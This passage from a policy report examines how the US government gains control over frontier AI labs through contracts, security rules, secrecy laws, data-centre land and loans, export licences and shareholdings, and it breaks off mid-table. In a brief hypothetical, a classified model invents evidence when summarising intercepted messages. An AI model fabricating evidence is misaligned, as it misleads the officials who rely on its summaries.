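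The proposal seems much better than a ban on foreigners. About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad, although many may now be citizens. A lab might still have to keep Chinese nationals out of some weapons tests entirely, because they cannot use the licence exceptions open to citizens of partner countries, and the policy under the arms-export rules is to refuse them licences.

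### What labs and the military already share

Claude was one of the few language models approved for the Pentagon's classified networks before the contract dispute. Fortune (2026) traces this to a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, the companies that provided the secure infrastructure. Working through such partners lets a lab supply customers who do classified work without needing many cleared staff of its own, but the lab learns less about how those customers use the model.

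When OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement in February 2026, it said that engineers with clearances would work with the department and that cleared safety researchers would stay involved. These employees can see problems that the rest of the company can't, but they can discuss them only with other cleared people who need to know.

In June 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a unit called Detachment 201: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, who had previously led research at OpenAI. They were to advise the Army for around 120 hours a year, and the Army said they would not work on projects that could benefit their employers. Their commissions give the Army advisers who know what the labs can do, but no authority over what OpenAI or Meta trains. The executives also learn what the Army wants,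 which is valuable to a supplier even if they never discuss a contract.

### Memorandum 11

The broadest federal policy on these matters is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June. It required the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies by early October to help secure the companies' most advanced technology. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, help vet staff, attack a lab's systems to find weaknesses, and improve the security of data centres. Labs can refuse this help.

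The memorandum is much stricter with companies that supply AI for national security work. Agencies must ensure that no company can block the use of a system they depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without federal knowledge and approval. If a company repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies, agencies must end its contracts and subcontracts as far as the law allows. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year but must report each one to the White House.

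These terms would remove the supplier's ability to shut the system off. OpenAI's arrangement may conflict with them, since its safety filters could prevent some uses. It is less clear whether a refusal trained into the weights also counts as preventing use. If it does, the government could demand a say in training, although the memorandum gives the government no new power to compel a lab that isn't a supplier. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai concludes that the memorandum's main purpose is to redefine the relationship between the government and frontier AI companies, which seems right for suppliers.

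Trump also ordered a plan for high-security computing facilities and a reserve of outside AI experts. The memorandum lets agencies develop their own AI when commercial products don't suit them, so the policy would allow a government laboratory. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, which company executives without clearances can't read.

### Secrecy inside a company

AI researchers are used to discussing a failure with anyone who might understand it. In classified work, an engineer may have to solve a problem with a few cleared colleagues when the expert she needs has no clearance. The company must also report suspicious contacts and adverse information about its cleared employees to the government, which may make people less willing to admit mistakes.

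Suppose an employee with a clearance finds that a classified model invents evidence when it summarises intercepted messages. If the public model did this, she could warn the whole company and perhaps publish the finding. With the classified model, she can tell her cleared managers, use a government hotline or go to an inspector general. If they do nothing, she can't take the details to a journalist, and leaving the company doesn't release her from the non-disclosure agreement.

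If only two of a lab's eight directors have clearances, the other six remain responsible for the company but can't examine some of its riskiest work. Under the September accord, an independent board committee is supposed to oversee how a lab monitors its models. If that committee's members have no clearances, they will have to rely on what managers tell them about classified versions.

Officials usually know less than a lab does about its models, but they often know more about classified uses. The agency sees the prompts, the results and the operation, while most of the lab's leaders see none of them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this gives the government more real authority over use, even if the lab keeps a contractual right to object, because the lab can hardly object to a use it doesn't know about.

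### Could the government make a lab's own work secret?

The ordinary classification system covers information that the government owns, produces, has others produce for it, or controls. It doesn't cover weights that a private lab trained with its own money. Two older laws do apply to private work.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive patent applications to defence agencies. If an agency objects to publication, the patent office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, but officials can keep renewing it. Roughly 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years. An inventor who discloses the invention can go to prison for up to two years. Inventors can claim compensation for an order. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received an order covering a cipher device he had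 designed. Academics protested, and officials lifted the order within months.

The Act is a weak tool against an AI lab because the process begins with a patent application, and labs can keep their best training methods as trade secrets instead.

The rule for nuclear information is far broader. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is "born secret", as lawyers call it: it is restricted from the moment it exists, whoever thinks of it, unless the government declassifies it. In 1979 the government used the rule to get a temporary court order stopping a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, and no higher court decided whether the rule is compatible with free speech.

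If Congress passed a similar law for AI, a training method could become secret as soon as a researcher discovered it, even at a university with no government contract. Such a law would be very hard to enforce. In 1946 the government employed or funded nearly everyone who knew how to build an atomic bomb, but thousands of people in many countries now work on AI training and publish much of what they find. A researcher might also not realize that her discovery was restricted.

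The existing nuclear rule could apply to some of what a model writes. If a model worked out a new warhead design from public physics, the design would probably be classified from the moment it was created, even if nobody with a clearance had helped. A lab could then break the law by sharing its own test results, which is one good reason to run such tests with the National Nuclear Security Administration.

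### Proposals for federal protection

*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 30 November 2026) argues that the US government must treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. On this view, the government would decide how much risk of theft is acceptable, and a lab could no longer accept weaker security to release a model sooner.

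A president could go part of the way towards this without Congress. He could refuse to buy from any lab that lacked cleared managers and hardened data centres, which would give officials a say in who runs the protected parts of the company. He could also make staff vetting a condition of export licences, which would influence who handles the weights. Under Memorandum 11, agencies could also vet staff for willing labs. Just Security's article suggests that the government keep the sensitive findings and send the lab only a recommendation about access. That would help the lab deal with a California law that can entitle employees to see reports about themselves, but the lab would be relying on advice it couldn't check.

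*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy plan from the same month, would go further by placing federal examiners inside the leading labs. The examiners would have constant, full access to facilities and to models still in development, and would test whether safeguards matched the danger and could prevent theft. The plan compares them to the examiners who oversee large banks and to Pentagon staff stationed in weapons factories. Agencies would also set hazard levels for AI and require stronger protection at each higher level, but the labs would keep control of their business decisions. Congress would probably have to pass a law before examiners could enter a lab that refused them.

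Other proposals would transfer less control to the government. A Senate bill from Todd Young and Mark Kelly would have the NSA look for weaknesses in advanced AI systems and issue guidance against theft and sabotage, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*. A lab could presumably ignore the guidance. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national programme to develop the hardware, software, staff checks and buildings needed to withstand the most capable foreign states. If the government later made that standard compulsory, it would in effect set the specifications for every frontier data centre.

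### Should the state run security?

The government can do some things that companies can't, such as investigating employees thoroughly and learning of a planned theft from intercepted messages. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that China could steal the best American models and quickly adapt them. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* treats the theft of unreleased models as the greatest concern, since these are often the most capable. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) points out that secure data centres take years to build, while models improve within months.

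Opponents of regulation reply that labs already have strong reasons to protect their models. They do, but a lab doesn't bear the whole cost of a theft. Suppose a theft would cost the lab $10 billion and the country $100 billion, and better security would cut the chance of it from 30% to 10%. The lab would save an expected

$$(0.3 - 0.1) \times \$10\text{ billion} = \$2\text{ billion},$$

and the country would save $20 billion. If the security cost $5 billion, the lab wouldn't buy it, although the country should want it to. The government could respond by paying for the security or requiring it, however, and would not have to run it.

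Government security isn't reliably better either. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had stolen the background-investigation records of more than 21 million people from its personnel office. Edward Snowden had a top secret clearance when he copied the NSA's files. If one agency held every lab's security plans, a single breach could expose them all.

The more serious objection is that secrecy would weaken outside scrutiny. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made this point about the unpublished model-testing framework in The Morning Dispatch's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. She said "we wouldn't know" if companies were building harmful capabilities and the government was using them. Clearances would make this worse, because the people who did know could go to prison for telling anyone.

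The government can guard a model without making everything about it secret. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withholds the details of how power plants defend themselves against attack but publishes many of its safety findings. Officials could likewise keep an AI data centre's defences secret and still publish evidence that a model deceives its users. But a dangerous capability is both a safety problem and something a foreign state would want to know about, so someone has to decide which findings are too sensitive to publish. If the agency guarding the lab also uses its models, it should not make that decision alone.

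## Government backing for data centres and chips

The largest frontier data centres now cost tens of billions of dollars each, and in the United States private investors put up nearly all of this money. Governments help with permits, land, tax relief, loans for power plants, subsidies for chip factories and licences to export chips. They could ask for some say over AI in return for any of this help, but so far they have mostly asked for other things.

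### Stargate

On 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, President Trump announced Stargate at the White House alongside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. According to SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), Stargate was a new company that would invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure for OpenAI over four years, including $100 billion immediately. The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment fund from the United Arab Emirates. According to AIwire's *Stargate Project Launches with $500B AI Investment Led by SoftBank and OpenAI* (2025), SoftBank took charge of the finances and OpenAI of operations. Trump promised no federal money but offered to use emergency declarations to get power plants built faster.

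The joint company was slow to start. According to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*, the company had signed no contracts, while Oracle and OpenAI were building without SoftBank. Stargate has since become a name for several separate deals. At Abilene in Texas, the developer Crusoe runs the site and OpenAI gets its computing through Oracle, according to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*. Oracle also owns the chips for a $53 billion site in nearby Shackelford County, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, and SoftBank owns the chips for a $32.5 billion site in Milam County, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam*. OpenAI uses the machines at these sites but does not own them.

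Much less of Stargate has been built than the headlines suggest. In April 2026 only 0.3 gigawatts were running, all at Abilene, and six other American sites were under construction, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Epoch's *Changelog* moved the expected opening of the last two Abilene buildings from July to November. If they opened by then, the site now has about 1.2 gigawatts, roughly an eighth of what Epoch expects Stargate to have by 2029.

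The federal government has done more for a newer project in Pike County, Ohio, on and around the site of the former Portsmouth uranium enrichment plant. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a 20-year lease there for about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity (OpenAI, 2026). SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build, own and operate the campus, partly on private land and partly on land controlled by the Department of Energy. The first 800 megawatts are due in 2028.

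Japan is to provide $33.3 billion for the gas-fired power plants, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The Department of Energy is Ensuring Affordable Energy Access in Ohio* (2026). The money is part of the $550 billion that Japan agreed to invest in the United States under a trade deal that also lowered U.S. tariffs on Japanese goods. Trump chooses the projects, so Washington directed Japan's money to the plants without paying for them itself.

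### Permits and power

Speeding up permits costs the government little. In June 2026 the Ohio campus became the first computing project in FAST-41, a federal programme that coordinates the agencies involved and publishes their deadlines, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*. The programme does not waive environmental laws and cannot speed up state permits. Ohio's environmental agency has found one of the project's filings incomplete.

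In return, the administration wants companies to pay for their own electricity. SB Energy has promised to pay for $4.2 billion of transmission lines. The U.S. Department of Energy says the campus will cut its electricity use or send backup power to the grid in emergencies. That could interrupt a training run, but it gives officials no say over what OpenAI trains.

State governments have as much power as Washington over the timetable for data centres. A 2025 Texas law requires new data centres above a certain size to let the grid operator disconnect them in a power emergency. For two months in 2026, Texas also stopped approving gas plants for data centres. On 19 November, it permitted 2.6 gigawatts of gas power for the Shackelford site (Thomas, 2026, *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*). Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect, has said she would pause all data-centre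 permits until the state has new safeguards.

### Federal land

A week before leaving office, President Biden ordered agencies to offer federal sites to AI developers (Gibson Dunn, *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites*, 2025). CRE Daily's *Biden Earmarks Federal Land for AI Data Centers* lists conditions including clean energy, American-made chips and prevailing wages. The order also sought federal testing of frontier models developed at the sites, a rare attempt to use land to influence the models themselves. Trump revoked the order in July 2025.

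Trump kept the policy of leasing land, however, and the Department of Energy listed 16 possible sites. In July 2026 it chose the investment company Brookfield to develop a 1.8-gigawatt campus at Paducah, Kentucky. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) says the whole project, including power plants, is to cost more than $100 billion, all of it private money. The same month, officials picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data centre at Savannah River, though the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026) says this is not a final award. Military land is harder to use because leases normally run for less than five years, unless officials decide a longer term is in the public interest, according to Perkins Coie's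 *Siting and Powering Data Centers on Federal Lands* (2025).

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), which offers land at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, requires the tenant to be majority American-owned and to accept continuing checks for foreign influence. Officials can demand that a person or company leave the project, and the tenant cannot appeal. The department evidently doesn't apply the ownership rule everywhere, since it leased the Ohio land to an affiliate of a SoftBank company.

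The Oak Ridge tenant may use the land only for purposes that the lease permits. The department could use that clause to limit which models a tenant trains, but its general lease requirements include no such limit. The AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* proposes that Congress impose tougher conditions on every federal site, requiring renewable power only, payments to replace lost local taxes, and monthly reports to a federal agency. Congress could add rules about models to those conditions.

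### Tax relief, loans and chip factories

Tax relief is probably worth more to the companies than land, and it comes with fewer conditions. Under the 2025 tax law, a company can deduct the full cost of new servers in the first year. If Oracle bought $10 billion of servers, it could cut that year's federal tax bill by up to $2.1 billion at the 21% corporate rate, instead of spreading the saving over several years. The company does not have to promise anything about how it uses the servers.

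Local governments bargain harder. Draft terms from Pike County (2026) would exempt the owners of the Ohio campus from property tax on each building for 15 years. The owners would instead pay $120 million in the first few years and about $5.4 million a year for each working building, for a total of $1.5 billion if they build all 17.

The Department of Energy's loan office can finance up to 80% of an energy project's eligible costs for as long as 30 years, with no maximum loan size. In November 2025 it lent the power company Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy. The department normally requires a first claim on the assets, shared with any other senior lenders, and monitors the project until the borrower repays the loan.

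The department generally cannot guarantee a loan for a project that will also benefit from other federal support, which makes it harder to combine a loan with other conditions. If the project is on federal land, the tenant must pay full market rent entirely in cash, so officials can't guarantee the loan and also take part of the rent in computing time. A contract to sell computing to federal agencies might also disqualify a project if the project needed that income to repay the debt.

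Chip factories get the most direct help. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, was awarded up to $6.6 billion of this for its factories in Arizona. A separate tax credit now covers 35% of the cost of a chip factory. A company can lose this help if it substantially expands chip production in China within ten years, and companies with large grants must share unexpectedly high profits with the government. The Trump administration has also taken stakes in companies in return for aid. These conditions affect where companies make chips and who profits, but not which labs can use the chips.

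### The argument over a federal backstop

At a Wall Street Journal event on 5 November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might provide a "backstop", or guarantee, for the company's financing. A guarantee would let OpenAI borrow more cheaply because the Treasury would repay the lenders if OpenAI could not. OpenAI then had about $1.4 trillion of commitments over eight years and expected to end the year with annualised revenue of just over $20 billion.

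Many people took this as a request for a bailout. Friar withdrew the word within hours, and the next day David Sacks wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that the country had at least five frontier AI companies and that others would replace any that failed. Sam Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He made an exception for American chip factories, and said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for them with officials. He also said governments might reasonably build their own data centres.

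Altman's denial covered loan guarantees but not tax credits. Nine days before Friar spoke, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend the 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. The credit would be worth $3.5 billion on a $10 billion data centre, whether or not the company succeeded. A guarantee costs taxpayers nothing unless the borrower defaults, and the guarantor can demand collateral, regular accounts and a say in what happens after a default. The credit could therefore have cost the public more than a guarantee while giving officials less control.

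Nvidia eventually gave OpenAI's landlord a backstop by guaranteeing a minimum value for the leases on the first 4.25 gigawatts of the Ohio campus, according to Data Center Frontier. If OpenAI stops paying, Nvidia will generally cover the gap between that value and whatever a new tenant or buyer pays, up to $105 billion. For example, if the guaranteed value were $60 billion and a sale raised $40 billion, Nvidia would owe $20 billion. OpenAI has promised to repay Nvidia for any such payment. Nvidia had reportedly considered backing of up to $250 billion, according to REBusinessOnline's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development*.

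If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia may also take over the lease, help find another tenant or arrange a sale. A government that had given the guarantee could have asked for the same rights. By refusing to give it, Washington kept taxpayers' money out of the deal but left Nvidia with much of the say over who would next use one of the world's largest AI data centres.

### A data centre on federal land

Suppose a company leases land at Oak Ridge on the terms above. Private investors pay $40 billion for a data centre, and the company builds a $5 billion power plant next to it. The Department of Energy guarantees a loan for 80% of the plant's cost, or $4 billion.

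A few years later, demand for AI falls and the company defaults with $3 billion still to repay. The department pays the lender and takes over the plant, which would sell for only $2 billion, so taxpayers stand to lose $1 billion. The department is also the landlord, so nobody can take over the lease without its written approval. If the department terminates the lease, it can keep the buildings without paying for them or make the company demolish them.

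These powers are less useful than they look. The chips probably belong to a cloud company or its lenders, who can remove them. The AI company can copy its weights to another site and delete them from the servers before it leaves. The department might get only an empty building, and the power plant next to it would have lost its best customer. As a lender, the department has an interest in keeping the data centre open, so it would probably approve almost any acceptable new tenant or ease the terms for the old one.

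In an emergency, officials may enter the site at any time without paying, for example to fight a fire or investigate a break-in. But the lease wouldn't entitle them to use the computers, read the weights or choose which jobs run. To use the computers, they would need the company's cooperation or an order under the Defense Production Act, which would be just as available if the company owned the land. Access to the site would mainly help officials shut the computers down, since anyone who can reach the switchgear can cut the power.

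The department can change the terms again when the lease ends. At a similar site in Idaho, the initial operating lease lasts at least ten years, and officials consider renewal after a formal review, according to Holland & Knight (2025). If moving would cost the company $6 billion, the department could demand concessions worth up to that amount, such as computing time or safety tests before each large training run. This is the hold-up problem from Hart's example of the power plant and coal mine, with the state in the position of the mine.

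Lenders will expect this and insist on a lease that outlasts their loan. If the loan runs for 20 years, the first renewal will come in the late 2040s, after the company has replaced its chips several times. The department would therefore do better to ask for what it wants before it signs the first lease, when the company has a strong reason to want the site but can still build elsewhere. In Ohio, officials seem to have used that opportunity to address electricity bills and to get SB Energy to pay for faster cleanup of the old uranium plant.

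### Gulf money and American chips

American companies have also turned to the Gulf states, which have money and cheap energy but need American permission to buy the best AI chips. The Commerce Department can attach almost any condition to an export licence. In December 2025, for instance, Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the United States got 25% of the revenue.

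The most important state-backed organisations are MGX, G42 and Humain. MGX invests Abu Dhabi's money in AI and helped found Stargate. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, builds data centres. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs both. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up Humain in 2025 to build data centres and develop AI in Saudi Arabia.

During Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and UAE governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus. OpenAI then announced a 1-gigawatt part of it called Stargate UAE, which G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. The UAE agreed to invest in American data centres on a similar scale. That November the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

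At Stargate UAE, each party can withhold something that the others need.

| Party | What it can withhold | Why it might hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Licences for more chips | It wants Gulf investment, and China would like the business |
| UAE | The site, its electricity and future investment | It needs new chips and the best American models |
| OpenAI | Its models | It needs computing power and investors |

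Suppose Emirati officials ask OpenAI to help them search citizens' private messages for signs of dissent, and it refuses. OpenAI can keep its model from doing the work, or withdraw it from the site. The UAE can threaten to cut off the electricity, or tell MGX to invest in a rival lab. Washington can support OpenAI by holding back the next shipment of chips, but it might prefer to protect the investment deal and tell the company to settle.

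If the dispute led to a break, the UAE would keep the chips already in Abu Dhabi and could use them to run other models, including Chinese ones. American officials can refuse new licences but can't take those chips back. The chips would be outdated within a few years, so the threat to refuse new licences would grow stronger with time. The theft of model weights is a more urgent risk, because if OpenAI kept its best model on those servers and the UAE seized the building, encryption might be the only protection. OpenAI could avoid this risk by keeping its most capable models in the United States, but then the Gulf site would be less useful to it.

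This leverage has worked for the United States before. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an agreement backed by the American and Emirati governments, and G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. But G42 badly wanted American chips and had few alternatives. A condition on surveillance or military use would be harder to enforce, because it would govern what the Emirati state does at home and inspectors could not verify compliance by looking at the hardware.

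### Control, or firms too important to fail?

A government that backs a company may find that it cannot let the company fail. For example, the Department of Energy guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, a solar-panel maker that ran short of cash in early 2011. The department had a strong contract but didn't want to be blamed for closing the factory, so it let private investors who put in $75 million be repaid before taxpayers. Solyndra still went bankrupt that September, and the government lost most of the money.

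So far the federal government has much less money directly at risk in OpenAI than it had in Solyndra. Sacks's argument that rivals would replace a failed lab is also fairly persuasive if only one lab fails. If OpenAI collapsed while demand for AI was strong, Anthropic or Google might rent the Ohio campus.

His argument is much weaker if the whole industry gets into trouble at once. An empty data centre would attract few new tenants, and Nvidia would be losing sales just as its guarantees fell due. The government would have political reasons to step in as well, after announcing Stargate at the White House and steering Japanese money to Ohio, where OpenAI forecasts 35,000 construction jobs. Officials would also worry about a foreign buyer getting the weights or China taking the lead.

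A government can gain control of a company by rescuing it. In 2009 President Obama made General Motors replace its chief executive before he would lend it more money, and the government ended up owning about 60% of the company. But Obama could credibly threaten to let General Motors go bankrupt, and it did go through bankruptcy. A government that believed a lab was essential to national security could hardly make that threat credible, and the lab's managers would know it. They could then take larger risks with borrowed money and concede less in negotiations over a rescue.

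The government would therefore do better to write its rights into loans and leases in advance. It could, for example, reserve the right to approve the next user of a data centre, to buy a share of its computing capacity at a set price, or to take custody of the weights if the lab became insolvent. Companies would accept such terms more readily while competing for land and loans than after becoming too important to fail. For the loans at least, Congress might first have to relax the rule against combining a guarantee with other federal arrangements.

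## Government shareholdings in AI companies

The US government owns shares in the chipmaker Intel and in US Steel, and in June 2026 President Trump spoke favourably of it owning part of the leading AI companies too. How much control a shareholding gives the government depends much more on its terms than on its size. The government owns about a tenth of Intel but has almost no say in how the company runs. It owns a single share in US Steel, which pays nothing but lets the president stop the company from closing a factory.

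### Intel

The Biden administration had awarded Intel grants for new American factories under the CHIPS Act. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to pay out $8.9 billion in exchange for shares. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, sets out the terms. The Commerce Department would get up to 433.3 million shares, at an average of $20.47 each. About $5.7 billion was for the factories, and the department released Intel from most of its obligations under the factory grant. The other $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military, and Intel hands over the matching shares as that money arrives.

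The stake comes with no board seat, and the department must vote with Intel's board on the choice of directors and on nearly everything else. It may vote as it likes only on proposals that would break the agreement, make it harder for Intel to meet its obligations under it, or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government. The last exception could cover many proposals, but it applies only when shareholders have a vote, and they don't vote on which chips Intel makes.

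This mainly protects Intel's managers from other investors. If 10% of the votes always go to the board, a shareholder who opposes the board and needs half of all votes must win about 56% of the rest (50 out of 90).

The agreement does discourage Intel from giving up majority ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. The department also got warrants to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel gives up that majority within five years. If Intel's shares were then trading at $40, the government would gain $4.8 billion at the other shareholders' expense.

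### US Steel

Golden shares give their holder vetoes or board rights out of proportion to the size of the stake. The British government introduced them in the 1980s to keep some control over companies it was privatising, according to Cooley, Carone and Liu (2025) in *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*. Several European governments did the same, until the European Court of Justice ruled that some of these shares unjustifiably restricted the movement of capital. Chinese state bodies hold similar small stakes in technology companies.

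The US government got its first golden share in June 2025. Japan's Nippon Steel had agreed to buy US Steel for $14.9 billion, and President Biden had blocked the sale on national security grounds. Trump allowed it on conditions, which Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025), in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*, summarise. The government can appoint one director and can veto

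- cuts to the $11 billion that Nippon Steel promised to invest
- a change of US Steel's name or headquarters, or a move of its legal home abroad
- transfers of production or jobs out of the United States
- large purchases of competing American businesses
- certain decisions on closing or idling plants, and on trade, labour and foreign sourcing.

The share pays no dividends and has no other votes.

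US Steel's charter requires the written consent of "Donald J. Trump" or his designee while he is president, and of the Treasury and Commerce departments at any other time. Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025) points out that this contradicts the White House's statement that the power belongs to "whoever the president is". In his November *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025), Trump chose a Commerce under secretary to exercise the vetoes and put a lawyer from the same department on the board. The companies had said the seat was for an independent director.

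The vetoes had their first test within three months. In September 2025 US Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City, Illinois, but promised not to lay off the roughly 800 workers there. Howard Lutnick told the company that Trump would use his veto, and US Steel reversed the decision, according to Associated Press' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision to Stop Processing* (2025). The plant's last working blast furnace had been idle since 2023, and the veto could not bring it back into operation. Nippon Steel's president admitted to a "minor difference" with Washington over the share's authority, according to Reuters' *Nippon Steel sees small gap with Washington over US Steel’s golden share* (2025). The plant's protection expires in 2027, eight years before that of the company's other sites.

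### Why one share gives more control than a tenth of a company

A veto lets the government block a decision even if all the other shareholders support it, which a 10% shareholding does not. Shareholders also vote on only a few matters, such as directors and mergers, while the US Steel vetoes cover decisions that managers would normally make. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the government took some specific rights and left Nippon Steel with the residual ones, so the government has no say in decisions that are not on the list. Vague phrases such as "certain decisions" may therefore cause years of arguments about what the vetoes cover.

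The government got this share through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a panel of federal agencies that reviews foreign takeovers. The panel's powers come from section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which does not expire with the rest of the Act. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* argues that a legal challenge would probably fail, partly because courts may not review a president's finding that a takeover threatens national security. Cooley and colleagues warn that the committee could now "effectively nationalize" any business with a conceivable link to security.

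That goes too far, because the committee can act only when a foreign investor is involved, and the companies can abandon the deal. But if one of the Gulf funds that invest in leading labs wanted a large enough stake, officials could ask for a golden share in the lab as a condition of approval.

### The proposals of 2026

Altman had been suggesting a government stake to officials for more than a year before the idea became public. In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy paper proposing a "public wealth fund", which would invest in AI developers and companies that use AI, and could pay the returns to American households. On 5 June Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public" (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). OpenAI would donate its shares, so taxpayers would not have to buy them. By July Altman was suggesting that every leading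 AI company give 5% of its shares, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would impose a one-time 50% tax on AI companies, payable in shares. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI, including data centres and advanced robotics as well as models. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. The president would nominate seven commissioners, from lists supplied by Congress, to vote the public's shares. Sanders told the Senate that the government would also have equal representation on each company's board, according to the Congressional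 Record.

Altman told Sanders that he couldn't support 50% but wanted to work with him on the general idea (Fortune, 2026). Dario Amodei has written that taxes on AI companies or on capital gains could pay for a basic income (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). Four people told the Washington Examiner that Trump's remarks surprised some of the companies he said he was talking to (*Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*, 2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, 2026).

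As of early December 2026, none of this is law, and no frontier lab is known to have given the government shares. In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund, but he cannot create one without Congress. The administration has kept trading grants for shares in other companies, and in May the Commerce Department agreed to do so with nine quantum computing companies. If Congress passed Sanders's bill, the AI companies would sue. IANS (2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service has warned of constitutional challenges. An obvious one is that the government must pay for property it takes.

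### What 5% of a lab would be worth

Suppose a lab is worth $1 trillion, roughly what investors thought Anthropic was worth in mid-2026. If it has 950 shares and issues 50 new ones to a public fund, the fund owns 5%, worth $50 billion, and an investor who had 10% now has 9.5%.

The income would be small. If the lab made a profit of $20 billion and paid out half, the fund would receive

$$0.05 \times \$10\text{ billion} = \$500\text{ million},$$

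or about $1.50 for each American. A lab that is still losing money would probably pay nothing. If five labs of this size joined in and the fund paid out 5% of its value every year, selling shares where necessary, each person would get about $37.

Sen. Bernie Sanders expects a $7 trillion fund to pay each American more than $1,000 a year, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Those payments would total $350 billion a year, or 5% of the fund. His bill forbids the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Private shareholders would receive as much as the fund, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, more than the whole S&P 500 paid in 2024. Sanders acknowledges that many AI firms aren't yet profitable.

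In a company with one vote per share, a 5% shareholder decides the result only when the other shareholders' votes are almost evenly split, with each side holding between 47.4% and 52.6% of them. Most leading AI companies do not have one vote per share.

Some AI companies, such as Meta, have founder shares with extra votes. Suppose the founders own 10 of every 100 shares, with ten votes each, and the state owns 5. All shares except the founders' have one vote. The founders then have 100 of the 190 votes, or 52.6%, enough to win any vote decided by simple majority. The state has 5 votes, or 2.6%.

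Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, its non-profit foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. A state holding ordinary shares could therefore not choose OpenAI's board, whether it owned 5% or 20% of the company.

A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can appoint most of the company's directors, so the state's shares would count only towards electing the rest. The shares might matter more in a dispute about the trust itself, because Anthropic has said that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without its consent. If a change required 85% of the votes, opponents would need just over 15% to block it, and the state could supply a third of that.

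### Proceeds, steering and binding

Supporters of state shareholdings have three aims, which they often conflate. They may want the public to share the proceeds of AI, the government to steer what the companies do, or the companies to stay tied to the state.

| Holding | Shares the proceeds | Steers decisions | Binds the company |
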